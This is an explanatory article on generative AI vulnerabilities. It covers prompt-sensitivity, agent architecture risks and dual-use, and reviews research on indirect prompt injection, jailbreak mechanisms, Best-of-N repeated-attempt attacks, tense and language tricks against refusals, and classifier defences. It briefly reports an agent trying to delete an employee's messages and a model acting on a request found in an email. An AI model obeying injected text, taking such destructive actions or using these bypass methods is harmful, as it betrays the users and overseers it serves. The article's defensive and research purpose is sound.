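# Prompt-sensitivity, architectural complexity and dual-use: three classes of vulnerability in generative AI systems

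## What a generative AI system is and what counts as a vulnerability

Generative AI systems produce text, images, code, audio or video, usually in response to instructions called a prompt. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) lists three differences from earlier AI: they serve general rather than specialised purposes, people often cannot tell their output from human work, and almost anyone can operate them. Researchers have described a great many weaknesses that can make these systems go wrong or serve an attacker. Many of these fall into three classes: prompt-sensitivity, architectural complexity and dual-use. Telling the classes apart requires some knowledge of how a model turns a prompt into an answer and what a company builds around the model before anyone uses it.

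### How a model turns a prompt into an answer

A large language model, the kind of generative model behind chatbots, consists of a very large set of numbers called weights. Software cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, passes them through the weights layer by layer, and gets back a probability for every token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the calculation until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

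P(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The prompt appears in every factor, so any word in it can shift any part of the answer. The prompt is a single sequence, and the calculation has no separate input for who wrote which words. Operators commonly have the software pick the next token at random, according to the probabilities, instead of always taking the most likely one. This is a large part of why the same question can get different answers.

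Developers set the weights in stages. In pre-training, they adjust the weights over an enormous collection of books, articles and web pages until the model predicts the next word well. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, gives the example of "four score and seven", after which a model learns to predict "years". A model at this stage is a poor assistant because it continues text, and a plausible continuation of a question can be a list of further questions. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a much smaller set of example conversations, in which each instruction is followed by an answer that carries it out, a step called instruction tuning. Human or AI reviewers then judge the model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

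Safety training works the same way, using examples in which the preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal. This gives the model a tendency to refuse rather than a rule, and it leaves the underlying ability in place. Rescorla stresses that current models can produce the unwanted material, which resembles what they produce for legitimate users, and that they will try to fulfil a request unless the provider takes special measures. The model therefore learns from examples which requests to refuse, and some of those examples are flawed. Debar, Laskov and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Security Challenges of Large Language Models*, the paper of a working group on attacks against these models, note that human annotators make both inadvertent and deliberate errors. Trained models follow some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. Rescorla points out that refusing harmless requests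 gives honest users a reason to try again with more insistent wording, which looks much like an attack from the outside.

### What a deployed system adds

A typical AI office assistant might read its user's mail, search company files and send messages. The model is one part of it. According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026), a large language model system also includes prompts, safety policies, retrieval components, memory stores, tool interfaces, plug-ins, monitoring components and human operators.

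Suppose Maria, who works in purchasing, asks the assistant to find out what a supplier wrote about a delivery date, check it against the contract and tell the warehouse. Before sending her request to the model, the software puts a system prompt in front of it, which contains the developer's standing instructions about the assistant's role and the company's policies. Some developers have tried to keep such prompts secret, but researchers have repeatedly got models to output them. Rescorla cites advice from OWASP, an organisation that publishes guidance on software security, not to treat the system prompt as a secret or a security control. The software may also add notes from earlier sessions, called memory (for example, that Maria likes short messages), and a list of available tools with a description of each.

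The model cannot open a mailbox directly, so it produces specially structured text that names a tool. A surrounding program, which Rescorla calls the agent wrapper, detects that text, runs the tool and adds the result to the prompt, typically without notifying the user. The model then produces another tool call or an ordinary answer, and the loop repeats until it produces an answer. For Maria's request, the loop might run three times, to fetch the supplier's mail, search the files for the contract and send the message to the warehouse. The file search is an example of retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt to give the model information beyond its training data. A system that chooses and carries out a series of actions in this way is an agent.

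The system also has filters and permissions. Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out, and are often separate AI models. Permissions determine what each tool may do, such as whether the mail tool can write to addresses outside the company, or whether the file search runs with Maria's access rights or those of a service account with access to everything. Software outside the model can enforce permissions, in which case they hold no matter what text the model produces.

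By the time the assistant writes to the warehouse, its prompt contains text from the developer, Maria, the supplier and whoever drafted the contract. Only the developer and Maria are entitled to give the assistant instructions.

### Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in the design, implementation, integration or operation of a generative AI system that someone can exploit or trigger by accident. Not every weakness is a vulnerability, because a flaw is harmless if nothing ever reaches it. An assistant that follows instructions it finds in emails has a weakness, which becomes a vulnerability when the assistant is connected to a mailbox that strangers can write to. A threat is the harmful event that the vulnerability makes possible, such as a contract reaching a competitor, and an attack is an adversary's intentional act, such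 as sending an email with malicious instructions. Risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact, so the same vulnerability can carry a small risk in an assistant that only drafts messages for its user to approve and a large one in an assistant that sends them without approval.

The definition includes the words "by accident" because a system can fail without an attacker. Rescorla mentions an agent that tried to delete all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on safety and alignment, though no attacker was involved. He says such cases are conventionally classed as AI safety and malicious inputs as AI security, but he traces both to the same unpredictability in the models.

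Whether misuse counts as a vulnerability is less settled. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes a policy definition of AI red-teaming, the practice of attacking a system to test it, that includes "potential risks associated with the misuse of the system" among the flaws and vulnerabilities to look for. Debar and colleagues' working group excluded the use of language models to write malware because the model mostly speeds up development, much as it does for benign users. They have a point, since a model is no more defective when it writes a persuasive letter for a fraudster than when it writes one for a charity. But the definition above covers the operation of a whole system, and a system that writes such letters for anyone, without checking who is asking or why, does have a weakness in how it operates. Dual-use counts as a vulnerability on that reading, though probably not on a narrower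 one.

People also confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction, and it is indirect when the text arrives in content the system fetches. If one of Maria's colleagues coaxes the assistant into writing a threatening letter, the colleague is using a jailbreak to get around the provider's rules. The supplier would be using indirect prompt injection if he hid a line in his mail that made the assistant forward the contract to him. He would be an outsider working against the user, and Maria might never find out.

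Willison (2024), the software developer who popularised the term prompt injection, complained that people kept using it when they meant jailbreaking. His test for prompt injection, given in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, is whether an application joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish the two attacks less sharply because a jailbreak can be the goal of an injection, as when a web page gets a model that reads it to drop its safety rules. They also list goals of prompt injection that need no forbidden content, such as stealing data or misusing a tool. The distinction matters for defence. A request to forward a contract is usually harmless, so training a model to refuse harmful requests does little to stop an attacker from injecting one.

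### Faults that appear only in some runs

An ordinary software bug can be traced to a specific place in the code. For example, if a programmer forgets to check the length of an input, anyone who sends an input that is too long crashes the program every time. The vendor corrects the line and ships an update, and that input no longer crashes the program. Much of the process for reporting and fixing vulnerabilities assumes that others can reproduce the failure and that engineers can locate its cause and verify the repair.

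Now suppose that the office assistant, given a certain kind of request, sends a file to the wrong person once in a hundred runs. A fault with probability p shows up at least once in k independent tries with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 1%, a tester who tries the request 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes roughly 300 tries to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. A company whose staff make 2,000 such requests a day can expect about 20 misdirected files daily, and an attacker who can try 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures assume that tries are independent, which probably underestimates the attacker's chance, because real attackers learn from their failures. Verifying a repair is no easier. If the developer retrains the model and the tester then sees 50 clean runs, the fault may be gone, or it may still occur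 in 1% of runs.

An operator could remove most of the randomness by always choosing the most likely token, and the fault would then recur consistently for one exact wording. But Rescorla's larger point is that nobody can reliably predict how a model will behave on new inputs, even inputs very similar to its training examples, so a model that now handles the reported wording may still fail on similar ones. There is also no faulty line of code to correct. *Generative AI Security* (Zhu, Mu and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as monolithic, meaning that different pieces of knowledge and abilities may share the same weights, and it is difficult to edit one behaviour without disturbing others.

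Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, a report from the research organisation RAND. They examined the systems' components, from training data to deployment interfaces, identified 31 classes of vulnerability and concluded that many are only partially patchable. They recommend treating some of them as structural risks, to be managed through design, operating limits and monitoring, and they want security tests to account for exploits that may work only some of the time. Because they analysed how the systems work and did not count attempted repairs, they give no figure for how often retraining succeeds. They also grant that some architectural weaknesses in traditional computing persist in much the same way, so the contrast with ordinary software is real but easy to overstate.

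It also applies to the model much more than to the system. Debar and colleagues note that language models are implemented in software, which has ordinary bugs. If the assistant's file search has excessive access rights, an administrator can quickly narrow them, and the change will hold on every run. David C recommends roughly this strategy in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He expects prompt injection to remain a residual risk that no product can fully remove, and he wants designers to concentrate on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

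Institutions have been slow to adjust. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a vulnerability and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. *Position* (2024), a paper on the gap between established disclosure practice and AI security, observes that the European AI Act uses harm and impact to define which incidents companies must report. A fault that appeared in 3 of 300 test runs and hurt nobody would therefore seem to fall outside the reporting duty. Georgetown University's CSET, a research centre on technology and security, argues that when vendors cannot secure their machine-learning systems, users and their organisations must make more of the security decisions. It calls for mitigation strategies that go beyond patching, partly because better ones could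 encourage people to disclose vulnerabilities that would otherwise go unreported. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on testing at Microsoft, includes among its lessons that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete.

### The three classes

Prompt-sensitivity is a vulnerability at the interface, where a change in the prompt that should make no difference changes what the model does. Architectural complexity is a vulnerability in the system's structure, where harm arises from how components connect and what each is permitted to do, rather than from one component alone. Dual-use is a vulnerability in the system's capabilities, because the same capability can be used for both legitimate and harmful purposes.

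All of them occur in the office assistant. On Monday Maria asks it to summarise a long exchange about a contract, and on Tuesday a colleague asks for the gist of the same exchange. The second summary leaves out the termination clause. If the change in wording caused the omission, rather than random variation in the output, the assistant is prompt-sensitive. This can happen without an attack. The supplier's hidden line also belongs to this class, because a sentence in a stranger's email should not change what the assistant does for Maria.

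That hidden line could do little damage if the assistant only read mail. But the assistant can also search confidential files and write to outside addresses. Each of these functions is reasonable, even necessary, but together they allow a stranger's email to make the assistant find the company's contracts and send them outside the company. Someone who reviews the functions one at a time can approve them all and miss this risk. Security engineers call such an assistant a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

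In the dual-use case, an employee with a grudge asks the assistant to study the finance director's mail and draft a payment request in her style. The employee needs no odd wording or hidden path through the system, because the assistant uses the same ability to draft the director's real correspondence. Every part of the assistant works as its designers intended.

In practice, the classes differ in where someone would have to intervene. Developers address prompt-sensitivity by working on how the model responds to wording. Engineers can address architectural complexity by changing connections and permissions, without changing the model. With dual-use there may be nothing to repair, since removing the assistant's ability to imitate a style would remove part of the product. The company can then only control who may ask for what and limit the harm downstream.

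No single work appears to set out these three classes together under these names. The scheme combines findings from three bodies of research. The prompt-sensitivity class comes from research on adversarial prompting and on robustness to wording. The architectural complexity class comes from work on agentic systems, such as *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which sorts 13 types of vulnerability by the system layer where they arise. Dual-use has the longest history of the three. *Identifying and Mitigating the Security Risks of Generative AI* (2023), which grew out of a one-day workshop at Google, traces the dilemma back to the synthesis of ammonia, which led to both modern fertilisers and the chemical weapons of the First World War.

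Rescorla comes closest to the whole three-part scheme. He builds his threat model on two difficulties, the unpredictable behaviour of models and the "architectural challenges" of systems with many mutually suspicious parties, and he separately calls AI a dual-use technology. The match is inexact because his unpredictability includes models that misbehave spontaneously, whatever the wording of the prompt, and his architectural challenges concern the parties behind the components (model providers, data sources, customers) at least as much as the connections between components. Earlier, in 2024, Zhu and colleagues had divided the field differently, treating AI as a target of attacks, a "fool" that harms security unintentionally, and a tool for attackers. Other taxonomies divide it by the stage of a system's life or by its technical properties.

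The term "architectural complexity" can mislead readers because its meaning differs between these literatures. Debar and colleagues use it for the interdependent layers inside a single model, which make that model hard to analyse. In the three-class scheme, it refers to the system around the model: the mailbox, the file search, the outgoing messages and the access rights that go with them.

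## How small changes of wording change a model's behaviour

Maria's colleague asked for the gist of an exchange instead of a summary, and the response left out the termination clause. This counts as prompt-sensitivity only if the two requests meant the same thing. Researchers measure prompt-sensitivity by how much a model's behaviour varies across prompts with the same meaning, so they must first decide which prompts are equivalent.

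Changing only the layout is the cautious choice, since nobody thinks a colon or a capital letter changes what a question means. Paraphrases are closer to what users do, but they seldom mean exactly the same as the original ("gist" suggests something shorter than "summary"). In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) treat a change to a test question as preserving its meaning if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had a language model check samples of their altered questions, and three experts labelled the kinds most likely to go wrong. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the checked cases.

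### The spread between the best and the worst format

A simple measure comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They run the same test under formats p₁, …, pₙ and subtract the worst accuracy from the best:

spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ)

Here are invented scores, in per cent, for two models and four formats.

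| Format | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer on separate lines | 81 | 76 |
| The same, with labels in capitals | 78 | 77 |
| Question and answer on one line | 84 | 75 |
| Options numbered instead of lettered | 62 | 74 |
| **Spread** | **22** | **3** |

A company that tested only the top format would choose Model A, which leads by five points in that format. But if its software numbers the options, the company will have chosen the model that does 12 points worse with numbered options.

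Testing more formats can widen the spread but never narrow it, so a spread over four formats is not comparable with one over four hundred. The spread also compares only total scores, so it can miss changes in individual answers. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right under each of two formats has a spread of zero, even though as many as 40 questions may have switched between right and wrong.

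Sclar and colleagues built a tool, FormatSpread, that generates plausible prompt formats by varying separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options. Testing every format in full would take too much computation, so the tool concentrates on those that look likely to score best or worst. On 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten random formats each, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points. The widest was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. In a run with 320 formats, GPT-3.5 had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. The effect persisted with larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning. Changing the format reversed the ranking of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2 by at least two points about 14% of the time.

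The median is a better guide than the 76-point figure to what an ordinary user of those models would have experienced. Other work from the period does report gaps larger than the median. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites, in its review of the literature, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts for Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 9.38% with the worst prompt.

### How much of it comes from the scoring

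For most of their results, Sclar and colleagues compared the probabilities the model gave to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice, without checking what the model would have written. This method is common and takes little compute, but it can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in slightly different words.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Where they could, they scored the answers both by the conventional method and with another language model as a judge, which was given the question, the correct answer and the response and checked whether the response matched. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under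 conventional scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. Under the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

The results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, make it unlikely that the judge produced this pattern by accepting everything. Conventional scoring on MATH already accepts equivalent expressions, and it showed about as little sensitivity as the judge's scoring did. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also supports the objection. Scoring each multiple-choice option by its best paraphrase, rather than only its original phrasing, narrowed the gaps between language versions of the same test.

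The largest spreads of 2023 therefore probably come more from the scoring than from the models. But Hua and colleagues' data also show that individual answers change with the template. They asked people to mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, every template led to the same verdict, which they present as evidence of stability. On the other 27%, at least one change of template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, that figure was 48%. Chance can explain little of this, because the software always picked the most likely token. The averages stay stable because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. A stable average doesn't help a user like Maria's colleague, who wanted one summary, if a change of wording makes that summary wrong.

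It also seems odd to call rigid scoring an artefact when so much software is rigid. An agent wrapper, for example, accepts tool calls only in a fixed format, so a correct answer in the wrong format fails there as it would in an old benchmark.

### Measurements on newer models

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, alongside open models, and asked them to answer multiple-choice questions by writing the letter of the right option. The table shows the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over six benchmarks.

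| Model | Typos, spacing, split or missing words | Extra characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing barely lowered most of these models' scores, though a language model wrote the paraphrases and may have tidied the questions. Damaging the words lowered every model's score by at least six points. Some of that drop isn't a defect, since people also misread garbled questions. The figures for GPT-5 come from a setting that leaves it little room to reason, and it would probably do better with more. However, reasoning doesn't remove the problem. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked through its answers step by step, it made fewer mistakes overall, but the loss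 from typos, missing words and extra spaces only fell from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

The study also measures how often individual questions flip, which the spread misses. It splits the total variance in right and wrong answers into two parts:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item measures how much questions differ in difficulty, and V_prompt measures how much the verdict on the same question changes with its wording. A question that a model gets right under every wording adds nothing to V_prompt, while one it gets right under six wordings out of ten contributes 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 before averaging. V_prompt made up more than a quarter of the variance for the commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. Each model answered each wording only once, so these shares include random variation, and Romanou and colleagues treat them as upper bounds.

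Other recent results are mixed. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things to deal with first, then repeated the questions in 262 paraphrases that two judges had approved, and found no statistically reliable shift. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studied vision-language reward models, which score a recorded course of action against a written instruction, and found that larger models within a family tended to be more sensitive to paraphrase. Reasoning made GPT-5.1 less sensitive but Claude Sonnet 4.6 more so.

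On this evidence, polite rewording of an ordinary question now changes a strong model's average score by zero to six points, far less than the headline figures from 2023 suggest. Individual answers still change often enough to matter, especially on questions near the limit of the model's ability. There is little evidence that scale alone will fix the problem.

### Why safety training misses some phrasings

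Whether a model refuses a request also depends on wording, because a model that learned to refuse from examples may not refuse requests that don't resemble them. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two explanations for why jailbreaks work.

One reason wording can change a model's behaviour is known as mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers a very wide range of text, including rare languages and unusual ways of writing, so a model learns to interpret requests in many of these forms. Safety training uses a much smaller and more conventional set of examples. As a result, the model can interpret and act on some phrasings that it was never trained to refuse.

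Their other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train one model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives are usually compatible, but an attacker can word a request so that they conflict, for instance by adding harmless-looking demands about the answer's form that an ordinary refusal would violate. Training on instructions then favours meeting those demands. Once the model has begun a cooperative answer, its training to continue text plausibly also makes a refusal less likely, because each token depends on the ones before it and ordinary text seldom reverses itself after such a start.

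Wei and colleagues used these ideas to design attacks on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on all 32 requests in a set drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing, and on over 96% of the requests once the researchers added a larger set of 317. The control experiments are more informative than the success rates. When the researchers kept the structure of an attack on GPT-4 but swapped its key demand for a neutral one, or inverted its rules, the restricted behaviour disappeared. A conflict of objectives explains this result, whereas the prompt's length or unfamiliar layout would not.

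They also argue that larger models won't solve the problem. Competing objectives come from what developers optimise for, and making a model larger doesn't change that. A more capable model also understands more phrasings that its safety training may not cover. They propose making safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

Both explanations are plausible, but one can attribute almost any successful jailbreak to one or the other afterwards, and neither predicts which rewording will work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes them as a prominent hypothesis and considers the specific reasons for these failures insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) attempts a sharper test. If safety training protects only against prompts similar to its examples, techniques that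 a model resists individually should succeed in combination, because the combination differs more from those examples. The paper reports that its combined attacks support this prediction. They may, but combining techniques can also create more conflicts between the model's objectives, so the result doesn't distinguish the two explanations very clearly.

### A test with language and tense

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, systematically varied the wording of harmful requests. They wrote 60 requests about threats familiar in Nigeria, including local fraud schemes, exam cheating, home-made firearms and election interference. Each request appeared in English and in Hausa, a West African language, with native speakers drafting the Hausa versions. In each language, it appeared in four time frames: present, past, future, and a mix of past and future. Three models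 gave a total of 60 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 1,440 answers. The table gives the percentage that were safe.

| Model | Past | Present | Future | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 60.0 | 30.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 19.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.3 | 44.2 | 66.7 | 34.2 |
| All three | 15.6 | 40.0 | 57.2 | 28.1 |

The order of the columns is the same for every model, but the effect of language varied by model. GPT-5.1 gave safe answers to 45.4% of the English requests and 30.8% of the Hausa ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 was safer in Hausa, at 44.6% against 37.1%. Gemini 3 Pro's rates in the two languages differed by 2.5 points, or six requests out of 240, which may be noise. These results differ from earlier research cited by Said and Sani, which found that in 2023 translating requests into languages with little training data got harmful answers from GPT-4 79% of the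 time. Said and Sani suspect that developers have since trained against that weakness.

Tense and language also interact. In the present tense, GPT-5.1's safety rate fell from 61.7% in English to 30.0% in Hausa. In the past tense, it was only 16.7% in English and 15.0% in Hausa. Testing the model only with present-tense English questions would have made it seem much safer than it was.

Said and Sani go too far in treating a question about how people once made a weapon as functionally identical to one about how people will make it. A historian might reasonably ask about the past, and a question about the future invites a vaguer answer, which is easier to make safe. Their reading has some support, because the most common kind of unsafe answer presented usable harmful detail as history, and a change of tense should not lead a model to give instructions it would otherwise withhold. Still, part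 of the difference between 15.6% and 57.2% probably reflects real differences between the questions.

The AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. It agreed with human experts on 86.7% of a sample of 270, and most of its errors were harmful answers it marked as safe. It also graded Gemini 3 Pro more leniently than a second judge, from OpenAI, did. Both biases suggest that the safety figures are, if anything, too high. Because the study used one answer per combination, the effect of wording can't be distinguished from chance on any single request, but the averages by tense are much more reliable because each is based on 360 answers.

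### Repeated attempts

A user who meets a refusal can try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If a single try succeeds with probability p = 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and success within 10,000 tries is practically certain. Such a model would still get an excellent score on a safety test that sends each harmful request once, because a single try almost always fails.

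Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, used prompt-sensitivity to attack models. They took 159 harmful requests from a standard test set and sent each one up to 10,000 times, until the model gave a harmful answer. Each try made random changes to the surface of the text that left it readable and added no argument or disguise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 0.6% of the requests when each was sent once, unaltered. With altered versions, the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests that had succeeded at least once, was 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. For GPT-4o it reached 89%. The changes contributed far more than repetition alone. With 500 tries, altered versions succeeded on 56% of the requests to GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the same text.

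The simple formula doesn't fit these numbers. A single p that gives 41% after 100 tries is about 0.5%, and it would predict over 99% after 1,000. The real attack was still at 78% after 10,000. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate (ASR) roughly follows a power law instead:

−log(ASR) = a × N⁻ᵇ

The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet imply an exponent b of about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves −log(ASR). The success rate keeps rising with more tries, but more and more slowly.

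Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain the discrepancy in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* Each request has its own p, and the simple formula holds for each one, but the success rate is an average over all requests, and those with a very low p hold it down. Suppose half the requests have a p of 1% and half a p of 0.001%. After 1,000 tries, nearly all of the first half and about 1% of the second half have succeeded, for an average near 50%. Putting the average p of about 0.5% into the formula would give 99%. Two groups like these produce a plateau, whereas a power law needs a continuous range of requests with lower and lower p. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, for large N and under mild conditions, a power law appears exactly when the distribution of p itself follows a power law close to zero. This also explains an exception in the original data. Every request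 to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so there was no remainder of requests with very low p, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success rates do not follow a clean power law. The mixture explanation doesn't depend on one, however, and it can be used to predict success rates from fewer tries. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that have not yet succeeded then shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵅ, where α reflects how many requests have a very low p. If 60% remain after 100 tries and α is 0.3, about 30% remain after 1,000. Using 100 tries per request, their method predicted the success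 rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive estimate.

They also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse with more tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random alteration of the text did worse than a rival method on a single try but overtook it by the fifteenth. Developers who test each request only once can therefore misjudge both how safe the model is and which attack to worry about. The predictions apply only to the kind of requests and the attack that supplied the data, and they assume that the tries are independent.

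### What newer models and classifiers have changed

Newer models have a lower p, but repeated attempts still make an attack more likely to succeed. VentureBeat, drawing on Anthropic's published evaluation of Claude Opus 4.5, reported attack success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at 10 and 63.0% at 100. These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks, but the pattern is similar. With a uniform p of 4.7%, the simple formula would give 38% at 10 attempts and 99% at 100, so here too some cases that resist repeated attempts slow the rise. The result also depends heavily on the task. In another test, in which the model operated a computer with extended reasoning, no attack succeeded even after 200 attempts.

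Classifiers, AI models that serve as filters, have made a larger difference. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) compared defences on prompts sampled from red-teaming. A model without safety training complied with about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. These figures fit Wei and colleagues' diagnosis fairly well, because they expected safety training to be weak against attempts to get around safeguards, and the sample consisted of such attempts.

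*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a successor that reads each answer together with the question that prompted it, because attackers had learned to get answers that looked innocent on their own. The final system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one strategy that got answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. However, experts working outside the reward programme did find universal strategies against an earlier version, using substantial effort and automated tools. The tests covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where a company can block aggressively because few honest users need the details.

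The paper reports that testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older classifiers in 695,000 queries, and 5 in an intermediate version of the new system in 569,000. If such finds came at random, 100,000 queries would have about an 85% chance of producing at least one against the older system and a 58% chance against the newer. People don't search at random, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the defence makes attacks harder without ruling them out. Repeated attempts on that scale are also easy to notice, which gives an operator who watches for them another chance to step in.

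### Unreliable answers and exploitable ones

A model's answer is unreliable if it varies with changes that should make no difference. It is exploitable if someone who would benefit from a different answer can get it, either by choosing the wording or by trying repeatedly. An answer is often both, but some cases are hard to classify.

*Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026) examined whether very small models can handle routine checks inside an agent. The smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, wrongly approved 1.2% of the cases it should have stopped under one wording of the instructions, and 100% under two neutral paraphrases. The model was hardly judging the cases under any of these wordings. It passed almost everything on for review with the original and approved everything with the paraphrases, and its accuracy was always close to chance. Testing only the original wording would not have revealed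 this, because 1.2% looks like a good result. The sensitivity to wording is a matter of reliability rather than security, because the operator writes the instructions and an outsider who can't change them can't switch the model from one behaviour to the other. But if the operator happens to deploy one of the approving versions, every bad request gets through and the attacker needs no skill.

When Hughes and colleagues re-sent a prompt that had produced a harmful answer, it worked again only about 20% of the time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes a stricter measure that counts an attack as successful only if all of k attempts succeed. If each attempt independently has a 20% chance of success, the chance that five attempts all succeed is 0.03%, while the chance that at least one does is 67%. Which figure matters depends on what the attacker wants. Someone after a single harmful document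 needs only one success, because they can keep the text, so the model's unreliability is no protection. A plan that needs the same prompt to work five times in a row would almost always fail.

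## Whether a model can separate instructions from data

A supplier who hides an instruction in an email succeeds only if the assistant treats it as if Maria had written it. Training can make this less likely, but whether training can prevent it entirely depends on how the text reaches the model.

### One sequence, several authors

The wrapper joins the developer's instructions, Maria's request and the supplier's mail into one text and puts a marker before each to show whether it comes from the system prompt, the user or a tool. Software converts the text, markers included, into a single list of tokens, and no step of the model's calculation checks who wrote which tokens.

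The markers do help. Fine-tuning uses many conversations in which the correct response follows the text after the system and user markers, so the model learns to give such text more authority. But a marker is only one cue, and it competes with where a passage appears, whether it reads like a command, how official it sounds and how well it fits the task. The wrapper can strip genuine markers out of the supplier's mail so that he can't forge one, but it can't remove an official tone.

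A model can mistake data for instructions even without an attacker. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, set up one of Microsoft's Phi-3 models as an email client, told it never to act on requests found in emails, and asked it for a summary. One email, about a team event, asked its reader to confirm receipt, and the model sent the confirmation.

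### What databases have and models lack

Security engineers have met this problem before, in SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose a website looks up a customer by pasting whatever the visitor typed into an SQL command. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can end the intended command early and add another, and the database will run both.

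Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. The program first sends the command with a blank where the visitor's name belongs, and the database determines the operation from that alone. The name then fills the blank, and the database can use it only as a value, for instance to compare it with stored names. Nothing the visitor types can change the operation, because the text never passes through the part of the database that interprets commands.

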